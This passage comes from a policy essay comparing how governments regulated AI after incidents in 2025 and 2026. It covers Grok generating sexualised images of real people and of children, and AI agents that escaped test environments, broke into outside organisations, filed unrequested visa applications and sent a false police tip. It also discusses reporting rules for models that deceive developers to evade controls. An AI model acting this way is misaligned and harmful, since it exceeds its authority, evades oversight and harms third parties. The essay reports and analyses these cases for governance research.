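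The other bill, Assembly Bill 1064, would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, among other things. The technology industry strongly opposed it. On 13 October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed Padilla's bill and vetoed AB 1064, arguing that such broad restrictions might amount to a ban on minors using these products. By Capoccia and Kelemen's standard, the vetoed bill is excellent evidence that an alternative was available, because both houses had passed it and only the governor's veto stopped it.

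The California Senate had passed SB 243 before the Raine family sued, so the lawsuit did not prompt the bill, though it probably made a veto harder. New York acted before California, passing a shorter law on companion chatbots in May 2025. California's law has applied since January 2026, and it is too early to say whether it will be copied as widely as the state's 2002 data breach law.

Character.AI has provoked different responses in two countries. In the United States, families went to court over whether the product had helped to cause a death. The Italian authority examined the company's notices, risk assessment and age checks. It was also worried about children, but it had only a privacy law to protect them with.

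### One incident in many countries

In the last days of 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok did so and posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had generated about 23,000 sexualised images of children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) also uses this figure. The episode is a better test of national differences than any of the incidents above because so many governments faced the same product in the same fortnight.

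Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026 and Malaysia did so the next day. They were the first countries to block it, according to Ng and Tarigan's *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (2026). On 14 January, X said that Grok would no longer edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing, according to Tech Policy Press' *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok Undressing Controversy*. The Philippines blocked Grok on 16 January. It restored access on 21 January after a technical review by several agencies, according to MARKETECH APAC's *Philippines lifts ban on xAI’s Grok after corrective actions* (2026). Malaysia and Indonesia had restored access by early February. An Indonesian official quoted by Marketing-Interactive warned that the ministry would reimpose the ban if it found violations.

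RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, saw the blocks as a turning point for Southeast Asian states, from late adopters to early movers. That is true of AI chatbots, but Indonesia had used the same method before. In July 2018 it blocked TikTok for about a week over indecent videos and restored the app after the company promised to filter them. In January 2026 it again blocked a foreign service, which it restored after negotiations.

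Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, instead wrote to X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January under the Online Safety Act of 2023, which requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content and remove it quickly. Ofcom (2026) explained that it could fine X up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever was greater, but would have to persuade a court that blocking the site was proportionate. Ofcom had already opened investigations into more than 90 platforms in less than a year, so an investigation was its normal response.

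The investigation also exposed a gap in the act. On 3 February, Ofcom said that it could not investigate the making of illegal images by the separate Grok app. The act covers services on which users share content with one another, search engines and publishers of pornography. It usually does not cover an image that a chatbot makes for one person without searching the internet, unless the image is pornographic, in which case the main duty is to keep children from seeing it. The act did cover the same image when Grok posted it on X. Its definitions had been written with social media in mind, and in 2026 they still determined what the regulator could investigate.

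Liz Kendall, the minister responsible, said the investigation "must not take months and months", according to Crowell & Moring's *UK Regulators Move to Curb AI Nudification Tools*. The investigation had lasted nine months by October, when Ofcom began deciding whether X had broken the law. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported that Ofcom had dropped the question of age checks after X changed its system and would focus on illegal content and complaints. It also cited Reuters' findings that Grok still sexualised pictures of people even when users said the subjects had not consented.

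Britain changed its criminal law quickly after the Grok scandal, but only because parliament had already passed the necessary legislation. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create an intimate image of someone without consent, or to ask for one. The government had not yet brought that offence into force when the scandal broke. It did so on 6 February 2026, so the scandal changed only when the offence took effect.

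Officials in other countries also relied on existing powers. French ministers alerted prosecutors and the media regulator, Germany's media minister called on the European Commission to act, and Italy's data protection authority warned of privacy violations, according to Carrier Management (2026). In the United States, where the removal duty in the Take It Down Act was not yet in force, California's attorney general opened an investigation under state law. The federal government was more concerned with Britain, and the State Department warned London that "nothing is off the table when it comes to free speech", according to Lawfare.

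The regulators talked to one another but acted separately. Ofcom and Australia's eSafety Commissioner belong to a network of online safety regulators, but Tech Policy Press' *Regulators Are Going After Grok and X Just Not Together* describes the network as a forum for coordination without enforcement powers, whose members work under different laws and cannot always share information. Acting separately mattered less than it might have because X seems to have changed Grok in response to all of them at once, so nobody can tell whether the blocks, the investigations or the bad publicity had the most effect.

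### How the European ban came about

The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. X had filed three annual risk reports, and Vergnolle found that none of them mentioned Grok. In one, X classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it was part of X's service or closely enough related to it. The Commission had not decided the case by early December 2026.

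Meanwhile the EU wrote a new rule. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package to simplify the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, mainly by postponing duties for high-risk systems. The proposal contained nothing about sexual images, but in March 2026, two months after the Grok scandal, both the Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament added a ban, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Parliament approved the final text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the ban has applied since 2 December.

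The ban covers AI systems that produce child abuse material, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. A supplier breaks the rule if its system is meant for this purpose, or if the design makes such material foreseeable and repeatable and the supplier has not taken reasonable precautions. The second condition fits Grok, a general tool with weak safeguards, better than the specialised "nudifier" apps that gave the ban its name. People and firms that use a system are liable only if they use it specifically to make such material.

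This is the clearest sign in any of these cases that an incident changed a law's contents, because the draft from before the scandal lacked the ban and the later versions included it. An EU directive of 2024 had already required member states to criminalize producing and sharing such images by 2027, but a ban on the tools was new. The ban passed quickly because a law was already in progress. In the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release, Arba Kokalari, one of the members steering that law through Parliament, told entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act" and also welcomed the new ban. As with the American gun laws, the direction of the legislature's existing plans mattered, and here a mostly deregulatory law came to include a prohibition.

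Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed its new ban on AI nudification tools and thinks regulators should enforce the rules they already have. That is a fair criticism in the case of X. But the strictest duties of the Digital Services Act apply only to very large platforms, and many nudifying tools are small websites, which the new ban does cover. Enforcing the ban against them will be harder. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) found nine of the ten most popular such sites still accessible the day after the ban took effect.

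### Matching incidents to rules

The table shows how long each country took to adopt a new rule after the event that made the problem a national issue. Identifying that event is partly a matter of judgement.

| Incident | Kind of harm | What followed | Time to a new rule | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits | State error | Algorithm register and a coordinating regulator | 2 years | Still in place |
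| Robodebt, Australia | State error | Royal commission and compensation | No general law after 7 years | Government still preparing one |
| Iruda, South Korea | Privacy | Fine and guidance under existing law | No new law | Chatbot back since 2022 |
| ChatGPT, Italy | Privacy | Temporary order, then a fine | No new law | Order lifted, fine annulled |
| Telegram deepfakes, South Korea | Sexual abuse | Heavier criminal penalties | 1 month | In force |
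| School deepfakes, United States | Sexual abuse | Federal crime and duty to remove images | 19 months | In force |
| Teenage suicides, United States | Self-harm | California's companion-chatbot law | 1 year | In force |
| Grok | Sexual abuse | Blocks, investigations, a British offence and an EU ban | 1 month in Britain, 6 in the EU | Blocks lifted, main investigations undecided, offence and ban in force |

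Every jurisdiction that passed a new rule on AI-generated sexual images responded with criminal penalties or outright bans. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026) finds that most laws on AI-generated child abuse material also rely on criminal law. It mentions an Australian bill that would punish people who download, supply or train AI for this purpose, though the bill does not focus on platforms. The reason is probably political as much as legal. Hardly anyone defends these images, the victims are often children, and a government can add an offence to a criminal code without building a new agency. The fight over children's access to chatbots in California was much closer because chatbots are popular and have lawful uses.

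Privacy incidents led to quick orders and fines but no new laws, because regulators already had a broad enough law. A broad law can therefore reduce an incident's long-term effect. Italy's Garante could stop ChatGPT in ten days without going to parliament, and four weeks later the matter was largely over.

Most of the incidents in the table happened in only one country, so the table cannot show whether the kind of harm or the country explains the response. The Grok scandal does show the effect of the country, at least for sexual images. In response to the same pictures, Indonesian authorities imposed a block, British authorities opened an investigation and French authorities referred the matter to prosecutors, and each had taken that kind of step before. *X's Grok deepfake controversy exposes fragmented global online safety enforcement* (Figueiredo, Santiago and Brandstätter, 2026) likewise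 attributes the different approaches to national legal frameworks. Existing powers determined what regulators did in the first weeks, while the kind of harm seems to have influenced what legislators later prohibited.

This supports, though not completely, the sceptic's view that incidents mostly reveal how a country already regulates. In Britain, parliament had already passed the new offence, so the scandal affected only the timing. In the Netherlands, the idea already existed, and the scandal turned a city's experiment into national policy. The scandal in Europe led to a prohibition that had not been in the proposal. In California, the result depended on which of two bills the governor chose to sign.

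The rules on sexual images have also moved closer together. By the end of 2026 South Korea, the United States, Britain and the EU all had laws against making or publishing them, although the laws punish different people. Countries agree much less about chatbots that harm their users, because none had a law ready for that problem. The rules on these chatbots are also the ones that a different first incident, or a different governor, could most easily have changed.

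## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and how governments responded

After Grok had undressed people in images at users' request, governments had to deal later in 2026 with AI agents that broke into other organisations' computers without being told to. None of these break-ins is known to have injured anyone, and most exposed no personal data. But the agents came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and several governments learned of the break-ins within a few months, so their responses to much the same kind of event can again be compared.

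### What the agents did

In May and August 2026, an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form instead filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the US State Department's live website (Hoefer, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, 2026). On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. In July, OpenAI agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it.

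Anthropic also disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, and that another had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Dempsey, in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, cites a count of tens of thousands of incidents across the leading laboratories, though many were presumably trivial.

The public learned of the Hugging Face break-in in July, the Medicare one in September and the visa applications in October. Google said nothing publicly about Gemini's break-ins for nearly two months, until The Wall Street Journal asked for comment. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from a British-American think tank, points out that the public had heard of such incidents only from independent researchers, government evaluators, the hacked companies and the developers themselves. Some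 places already required developers to report serious incidents, but none of the cases had become public through these laws.

### Eighty-three days

The Medicare incident is the best documented, because in November the Australian government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on them. OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the email a day and a half later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

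OpenAI thus took 83 days to tell the Australian government: 54 before its security team recorded the break-in and 29 after. A legal deadline would have shortened only the second period, because such deadlines normally run from the day a company discovers the incident. A 15-day deadline would have required OpenAI to write by 27 August, and a 72-hour deadline by 15 August. Neither would have helped the government read OpenAI's email sooner.

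The Philadelphia case is similar. The model sent its tip in July, Anthropic noticed in late September, and the police heard in early October. They complained of a delay of about two months, nearly all of which passed before Anthropic knew. If these cases are typical, a duty to keep and check good records of what agents do would save more time than a tighter deadline. GovAI recommends specifying which data developers must preserve and improving ways to trace an agent's actions to the company responsible.

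### Incidents below the threshold

By July 2025, only China and the EU required reporting of incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California followed with Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

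California's definition covers four situations:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law reserves the word "catastrophic" for single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
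4. A model deceives its developer to get round its controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

OpenAI had lost control of its agents at Hugging Face in the ordinary sense, but nobody was hurt. The fourth situation doesn't require injury, but it requires evidence of catastrophic risk, which is hard to find in a break-in at one company. According to GovAI, California officials said the incident did not meet the threshold. Fischer and Presta think no breakout so far clearly has. The threshold is probably high for political reasons, since Governor Newsom had vetoed a broader AI safety bill in 2024 and its successor focused on disasters.

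The EU's AI Act has a similar problem. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the rules for these models. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition of a serious incident, which covers any incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights; or serious harm to property or the environment. DLA Piper notes that industry has criticised many of these terms as vague or undefined.

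The Hugging Face break-in arguably led to none of these. Had the agents taken Europeans' personal data, the third result might have applied, since the EU treats data protection as a fundamental right. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines are not binding. OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office anyway, so nobody has had to decide whether it qualified as a serious incident. actlegal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which makes it easier for a company to report when in doubt.

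Both laws depend on what an incident causes, but guidance that American federal agencies published in October defines a "control incident" by what the agent does. An agent causes one if it takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. Events in which an outsider tricks the agent into misbehaving, for example by hiding instructions in a web page, do not count. The guidance defines a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. The Hugging Face break-in would surely count as a control incident. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look much like one too, although nobody hacked anything.

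A definition based on behaviour catches warnings that one based on harm misses, but it can also produce far more reports than anyone can read. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If developers sent it 20,000 reports, each person would have more than 550 to handle. The American definition relies on the word "significant" to prevent this, but nobody has yet had to decide what that means in a disputed case. GovAI would still make it compulsory to report near misses.

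California's definition is already spreading. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' Senate Bill 315, which both take effect at the beginning of 2027, cut the deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition. States copied California's data breach law in much the same way, varying the details but keeping the basic idea. The duty in those laws applied to most companies that lost personal data, whereas the new duty has not clearly applied to any known breakout. Each additional state that adopts the new duty adds a legislature that would have to amend it.

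### The United States

State attorneys general acted first, using laws that were not specific to AI. On 3 August, 15 of them told OpenAI to keep all its records of the Hugging Face incident and said that it might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes, among others. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena for documents on 20 August. In early September, Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, announced an investigation into the incident, which the state's AI safety law had not required OpenAI to report. He issued a subpoena on 30 September, by then referring to "incidents" in the plural.

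It is less clear whether anyone has broken the law. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Fischer and Presta argue that when an agent acts by itself, it is unclear whose intention a prosecutor could prove.

The White House relied on agreements and demands. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general) and promised four layers of controls and audits. The commitments are voluntary, but the administration has since set deadlines for them. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had until the end of the month to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, and that minimum standards for their internal controls were due by 31 January 2027.

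In early October President Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Days later, after Anthropic had disclosed the visa applications, the task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly repair any harm. At its first formal meeting, it assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, to design a process for reporting such incidents.

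The day after that meeting, the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the guidance on control incidents. It covers agents that companies are training or evaluating, so it closely fits the summer's incidents. Under the guidance, developers should preserve the evidence after an incident, reconstruct what the agent did and find the root cause, and they should strengthen their controls before running the system again. It also sets up channels for reporting incidents and near misses to the three agencies.

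These measures are all voluntary. As Fischer and Presta noted at the end of November, no federal law clearly requires a company to report a breakout. The task force said "must", but a developer that ignored it would not obviously have broken any law, though it might hesitate to offend an administration it had just signed an accord with. July's House bill on shutting down risky models would have gone much further.

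### The European Union

The EU already had an AI law and a regulator. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Legislators had set that date two years earlier, so the incident did not affect it.

The AI Office reviewed documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had provided voluntarily, found them insufficient, and sent both companies formal requests for information, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). On security, the office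 asked whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

These topics suggest that the vague definition of a serious incident may matter less than it first seems. Besides reporting incidents, companies that build such models must also work out what dangers the models could create and take steps to limit them under the act. The AI Office could therefore accuse OpenAI of testing its agents carelessly without first proving that the break-in was a reportable event.

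OpenAI and Anthropic could instead argue that the act does not apply at all. It exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, and some lawyers say this exemption covers the tests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, which means tests that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory. A test in which an agent accidentally reaches a real company fits neither category well. If the lawyers are right, the act would cover a model when a customer uses it but exempt many of the tests during which the known breakouts happened. The legislators probably did not intend this, since they wrote the exemption to protect researchers whose experiments affect nobody else.

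On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal cases could open that month or slip into January, and a company that has broken the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). These cases may also take a long time, since the EU case against X over Grok had by then been open for more than ten months without a decision. Even so, of the governments compared here, only the EU and California already have binding rules written for such models and an office with the power to enforce them.

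### Australia

Australia had no AI regulator or AI safety law. In September its government commissioned a rapid review. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet ran it with the cybersecurity coordinator, the signals intelligence agency, the AI Safety Institute and others. On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them.

Albanese told reporters that the recommendations included mandatory reporting by AI companies. But Recommendation 3 is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Under Recommendation 8, departments would consider criminal law options, including a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model does harm that reasonable steps could have prevented. A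 government can accept both recommendations in full, consider the measures, and adopt none of them.

Albanese himself went further, announcing a regulator that could impose significant penalties and saying that AI legislation with mandatory protections would go to parliament in 2027, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). Companies would have to notify the government rapidly of incidents, maintain security at every stage of development and let outsiders evaluate their models. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the AI Safety Institute would carry out the evaluations. None of this is law yet, and the government has not said how large the penalties would be.

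Prosecutors would have to show only that the company had been careless, not that anyone intended the break-in, so the offence would address the gap Fischer and Presta see in American law. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". It is unclear whether the Medicare break-in broke any existing Australian law, and OpenAI will not face criminal penalties for it. Albanese avoided saying whether the proposed laws would have covered it.

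Albanese also called Australia a "first mover", according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). The country could be among the first to make careless development of an AI model a crime, but China, the EU and California already had reporting duties. Several of the proposed obligations also resemble rules abroad. California, for example, already requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, a duty the Australian government is considering.

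In some ways the response follows Australia's habit of creating a new regulator for a new technology. In 2015 the government appointed an eSafety Commissioner, which describes itself as the world's first agency for online safety, and since December 2025 the commissioner has enforced a ban on social media accounts for children under 16. AI legislation was already on its way before the break-in, so the incident probably influenced what the legislation contained more than whether there would be any, as was the case with the Grok scandal in Europe.

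The Australian government promised a regulator two months after OpenAI's email, whereas the reforms after Robodebt were still unfinished after seven years. In the Medicare case, a foreign company was the wrongdoer and the government was its victim, so the new rules would mostly restrict parties other than the government. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report such breaches, and acknowledged that reporting was currently their choice. A reporting duty would cost them much less than the licensing deals with copyright holders that the same government was demanding.

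The government has not published the review itself, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. The 18 recommendations include only the options that officials kept, so they do not show which ones officials rejected.

### What a candid report can cost

A useful incident report explains what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that the same facts would help a plaintiff or prosecutor. The problem is most acute for American developers, because the federal government has asked them to report quickly and fully while state attorneys general are issuing subpoenas. A frank report to the federal government could therefore become evidence in a state case, such as one in Alabama.

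GovAI suggests testing safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and honestly. Australia's Recommendation 4 is similar and mentions the country's existing "limited use" rules, which restrict what the government can do with information that companies share after a cyberattack. Such protection works best if it covers the report but not the underlying facts, so that investigators can still use facts they find another way. Otherwise a company could escape the consequences of a serious failure by being the first to describe it.

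Australia is considering both this protection and the new criminal offence, and the two could work against each other. A company whose model has done serious harm has the most to lose from reporting it, and the threat of prosecution gives it more reason to stay silent unless the protection is generous. The public would probably not accept generous protection after a fatal incident, but governments are freer to choose now because the recent incidents did so little damage.

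### Who took charge

| Government | Who took charge | Remedy already available | Binding by early December 2026 | Announced, voluntary or not yet in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | A White House task force under the intelligence director, with security officials | None written for AI agents | No clear duty to report breakouts | The accord, the demand for disclosure and the October guidance |
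| US states | Attorneys general | Consumer-protection and privacy law | Subpoenas; California's reporting duty, above a high threshold | New York and Illinois reporting laws, from 2027 |
| European Union | The Commission's AI Office | The AI Act | Duties to report serious incidents and reduce risks, with fines | Formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Australia | The Prime Minister's department | No AI law; a plan for one | Nothing new | A regulator, mandatory reporting and perhaps a new offence |

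Authorities that already had suitable powers took charge, as central banks and securities regulators did with bitcoin. The attorneys general enforce consumer law, so they treated the Hugging Face break-in as a possible harm to consumers. The AI Office enforces a product law, so it asked how the companies test and monitor their models.

In the United States and Australia, nobody had clear authority over AI agents, so the head of government could choose who would handle them. Trump gave the problem to intelligence and defence officials. Albanese had his own department coordinate a review and then promised a separate regulator, although he could have left the matter to Australia's cybersecurity agencies. If the incidents of 2026 have a lasting effect on who regulates AI, it will most likely be in these two countries, because the task will have gone to institutions that are new or did not have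 it before. The European arrangement would look much the same if the agents had stayed in their test environments.

The American task force and the Australian government began demanding rapid reporting after an agent interfered with a government website. California's legislature likewise passed its data breach law after hackers took legislators' own payroll records. Officials may respond faster when they are among the victims, but the task force is weak evidence for this. The White House had announced the task force only days before it demanded reports, and it might have done so anyway.

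The comparison between countries is also limited because, unlike in the Grok scandal, each government was reacting to a somewhat different set of incidents. Australia had been hacked, which may explain a new regulator there as much as any national habit does. The EU began with the Hugging Face and Anthropic break-ins and chose to investigate. It probably would have done so whoever the victims were, because investigating was the power it had.

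Australia has not yet settled how it will define an incident. Recommendation 3 refers to both cyber incidents and "misaligned behaviour", meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions. If parliament adopts that wording in 2027, Australia will have a compulsory duty based on what a model does, which is closer to the voluntary American guidance than to EU and Californian law.

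## How far national AI rules differ, and why

The governments that responded to the agent incidents of 2026 had the developers on their own territory, had a law covering such models, or had been hacked. Most countries are in none of these positions. They use models built by foreign companies that they cannot license or tax, but they are still writing rules for those models. Their rules show how far countries had diverged before the incidents of 2026 could have had much influence.

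### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compares the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, including France, Japan, Kenya and Peru. No company based in these jurisdictions has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold in California's AI safety law.

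The researchers collected laws, official guidance, strategies and draft bills published by 30 July 2026. They kept those that defined general-purpose AI (or a type of it, such as generative AI) or dealt with risks specific to it. They then looked for provisions on assessing large-scale risks, testing models, banning certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They used language models to propose most of the codings, checked every coding against the original text, and had outside experts review the results for every jurisdiction. When a completed search found nothing, they recorded that as a result.

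Researchers found 382 provisions in 101 documents from twenty jurisdictions. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of the four areas, or fifteen if regional rules such as Dubai's are excluded. But only 85 provisions, or 22 per cent, were legally binding, and the EU and Brazil accounted for 44 of those. Ten jurisdictions had no binding provisions of their own. South Africa had no provisions of any kind, having withdrawn its draft AI policy in April 2026.

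Few of the binding rules apply to the companies that build the models. Britain has twelve binding provisions, all in the Online Safety Act and a 2026 criminal law, and none puts a duty on a model's developer. Only the EU and South Korea base duties on a property of the model itself, and their thresholds differ. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, though the developer can dispute this. South Korea's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, and it adds two further conditions. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore be presumed to fall in the EU's strictest category but would be outside South Korea's.

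Of the 144 institutions that Schwab and colleagues identified, 113 existed before they took on AI. The other 31 were created for it, and only four of those have enforcement powers, including one that exists only in a Kenyan bill. This is to be expected, since authorities with existing powers also took charge of bitcoin and the first AI incidents.

Schwab and colleagues chose the jurisdictions by hand and based their four areas partly on the EU's AI Act, so the EU was bound to do well. Legal form is also an imperfect guide to how much pressure companies feel. Japan has no binding rules in the sample, but a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI risks its licence. The figure of 22 per cent therefore understates how much compulsion there is.

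### Reporting through older channels

Reporting was the weakest area. Only 27 provisions dealt with it, and ten jurisdictions had no reporting duty of their own. To be enforceable, a reporting duty needs a recipient, an event that triggers it, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. Only three provisions stated both a deadline and a consequence. Two are in EU law, and the third is in a Brazilian resolution that requires reports of harm from the courts' own use of generative AI to reach an oversight body within 72 hours.

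The EU built a new channel for reporting AI incidents. Israel, India and South Korea mostly used channels they already had, which were designed for financial crime, cyber incidents, breaches of personal or health data, and harmful online content. South Korea's general AI law puts duties on developers but creates no channel for reporting incidents. Under voluntary guidelines from the Financial Services Commission, financial firms report AI incidents that could threaten the financial system, using the channel they already used for other failures, but a hospital using the same model has no equivalent channel.

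Countries have good reason to reuse an existing reporting channel for AI failures because the regulator already knows the firms, the firms know whom to contact, and the law already recognises the harm. But the channel keeps its original reporting criteria, so it works only for AI failures that resemble the failures it was built for.

In India, for example, the computer emergency response team, CERT-In, requires organisations to report cyber incidents within six hours of noticing them, and its guidelines list AI-assisted attacks among those covered. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's server at midnight and staff noticed at nine in the morning, the hospital would have until three in the afternoon to report it. The duty applies because the event is an ordinary intrusion, whoever or whatever carried it out.

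Even so, the hospital can only report incidents it has noticed. The developer may learn of one first, as OpenAI did with the Medicare break-in, but none of the five Indian reporting provisions in the sample applies to developers.

If the hospital's AI system recommends the wrong dose to hundreds of patients without a break-in, server outage or data leak, the six-hour duty does not apply, however many patients are harmed. Rules on medical devices might apply.

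The table applies the ordinary meaning of three inherited triggers to six kinds of AI failure.

| AI failure | Cyber incident | Personal data breach | Financial service outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks into another organisation's server | Yes | Only if it obtains personal data | Only if it stops a financial service |
| A chatbot shows users one another's conversations | Probably | Yes | No |
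| A bank's AI system crashes and stops payments | Not without an attack | No | Yes |
| A chatbot encourages a user to self-harm | No | No | No |
| A model wrongly marks thousands of people as benefit cheats | No | No | No |
| A model evades its developer's monitoring inside the laboratory | Probably not | No | No |

These triggers miss failures that involve no outage or unauthorised access. They also miss harm that becomes visible only across many organisations, because each organisation has to report only on its own systems. Some financial regulators require firms to look for common causes behind separate incidents, but Schwab and colleagues found no such requirement in the AI rules they studied.

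Governments can adapt existing reporting rules to AI. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, for example, tells financial firms to report suspicions that arise from the use of generative AI or deepfakes. But an event still has to look like fraud or money laundering to be reportable.

Older incidents influence AI rules in this way because earlier legislators had hackers, thieves and lost records in mind. Some details have probably carried over too. EU data-protection law gives companies 72 hours to report a breach, and both the Brazilian courts' resolution and New York's new law for AI developers use the same figure. But Schwab and colleagues did not trace the duties to particular events. Breach notification began with a stolen payroll database in California, while the origins of most other channels are harder to identify.

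This borrowing does not yet amount to lock-in. Seven of the eight borrowed duties are in guidance, which an agency can rewrite without a legislature's approval, and South Korea was already consulting on a reporting rule under its AI law in the summer of 2026. The EU built a new channel although it could have used older ones, so borrowing was not the only option.

### California and the EU

Laws written specifically for AI also differ in how they classify harm. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) compared California's Senate Bill 53 with the EU's AI Act. They found that California's "catastrophic risk", which depends on numbers of casualties or dollars of damage, has no direct equivalent in the EU, and that the EU counts breaches of fundamental rights, which California's law leaves out.

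The difference affects what companies must report. If a thief copies the weights of a powerful model and nobody has used them yet, California's law does not require the company to report the theft, because nobody has died or been injured. The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show how they will meet their duties under the act, calls for a report within five days. If a widely used model discriminates against job applicants from one ethnic group, the EU may treat that as a serious incident, but it would almost never qualify as one in California.

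Neither law deals well with harm that builds up slowly, because both assess incidents one at a time. OpenAI has disclosed that hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT users a week show signs of possible psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking, but there is no single event to report. Gomez and colleagues also found that neither law makes companies report near misses or treats irreversible harm as a general reason to report early. They argue that waiting for confirmed harm is a particular problem because developers who see the early signs often cannot see the damage, and the people who do see it cannot see its cause.

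Each approach has a practical weakness. A company can count deaths more easily than it can decide, within days, whether it has breached an obligation that protects fundamental rights. But a company that has to finish counting deaths before it reports an incident cannot report it early.

New York adopted California's definition, but according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), its earlier draft set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports that as of May 2026, no jurisdiction outside the EU, California and New York had made AI-specific incident reporting compulsory. An earlier count included China, so the total probably depends on whether one counts broader duties that also cover AI.

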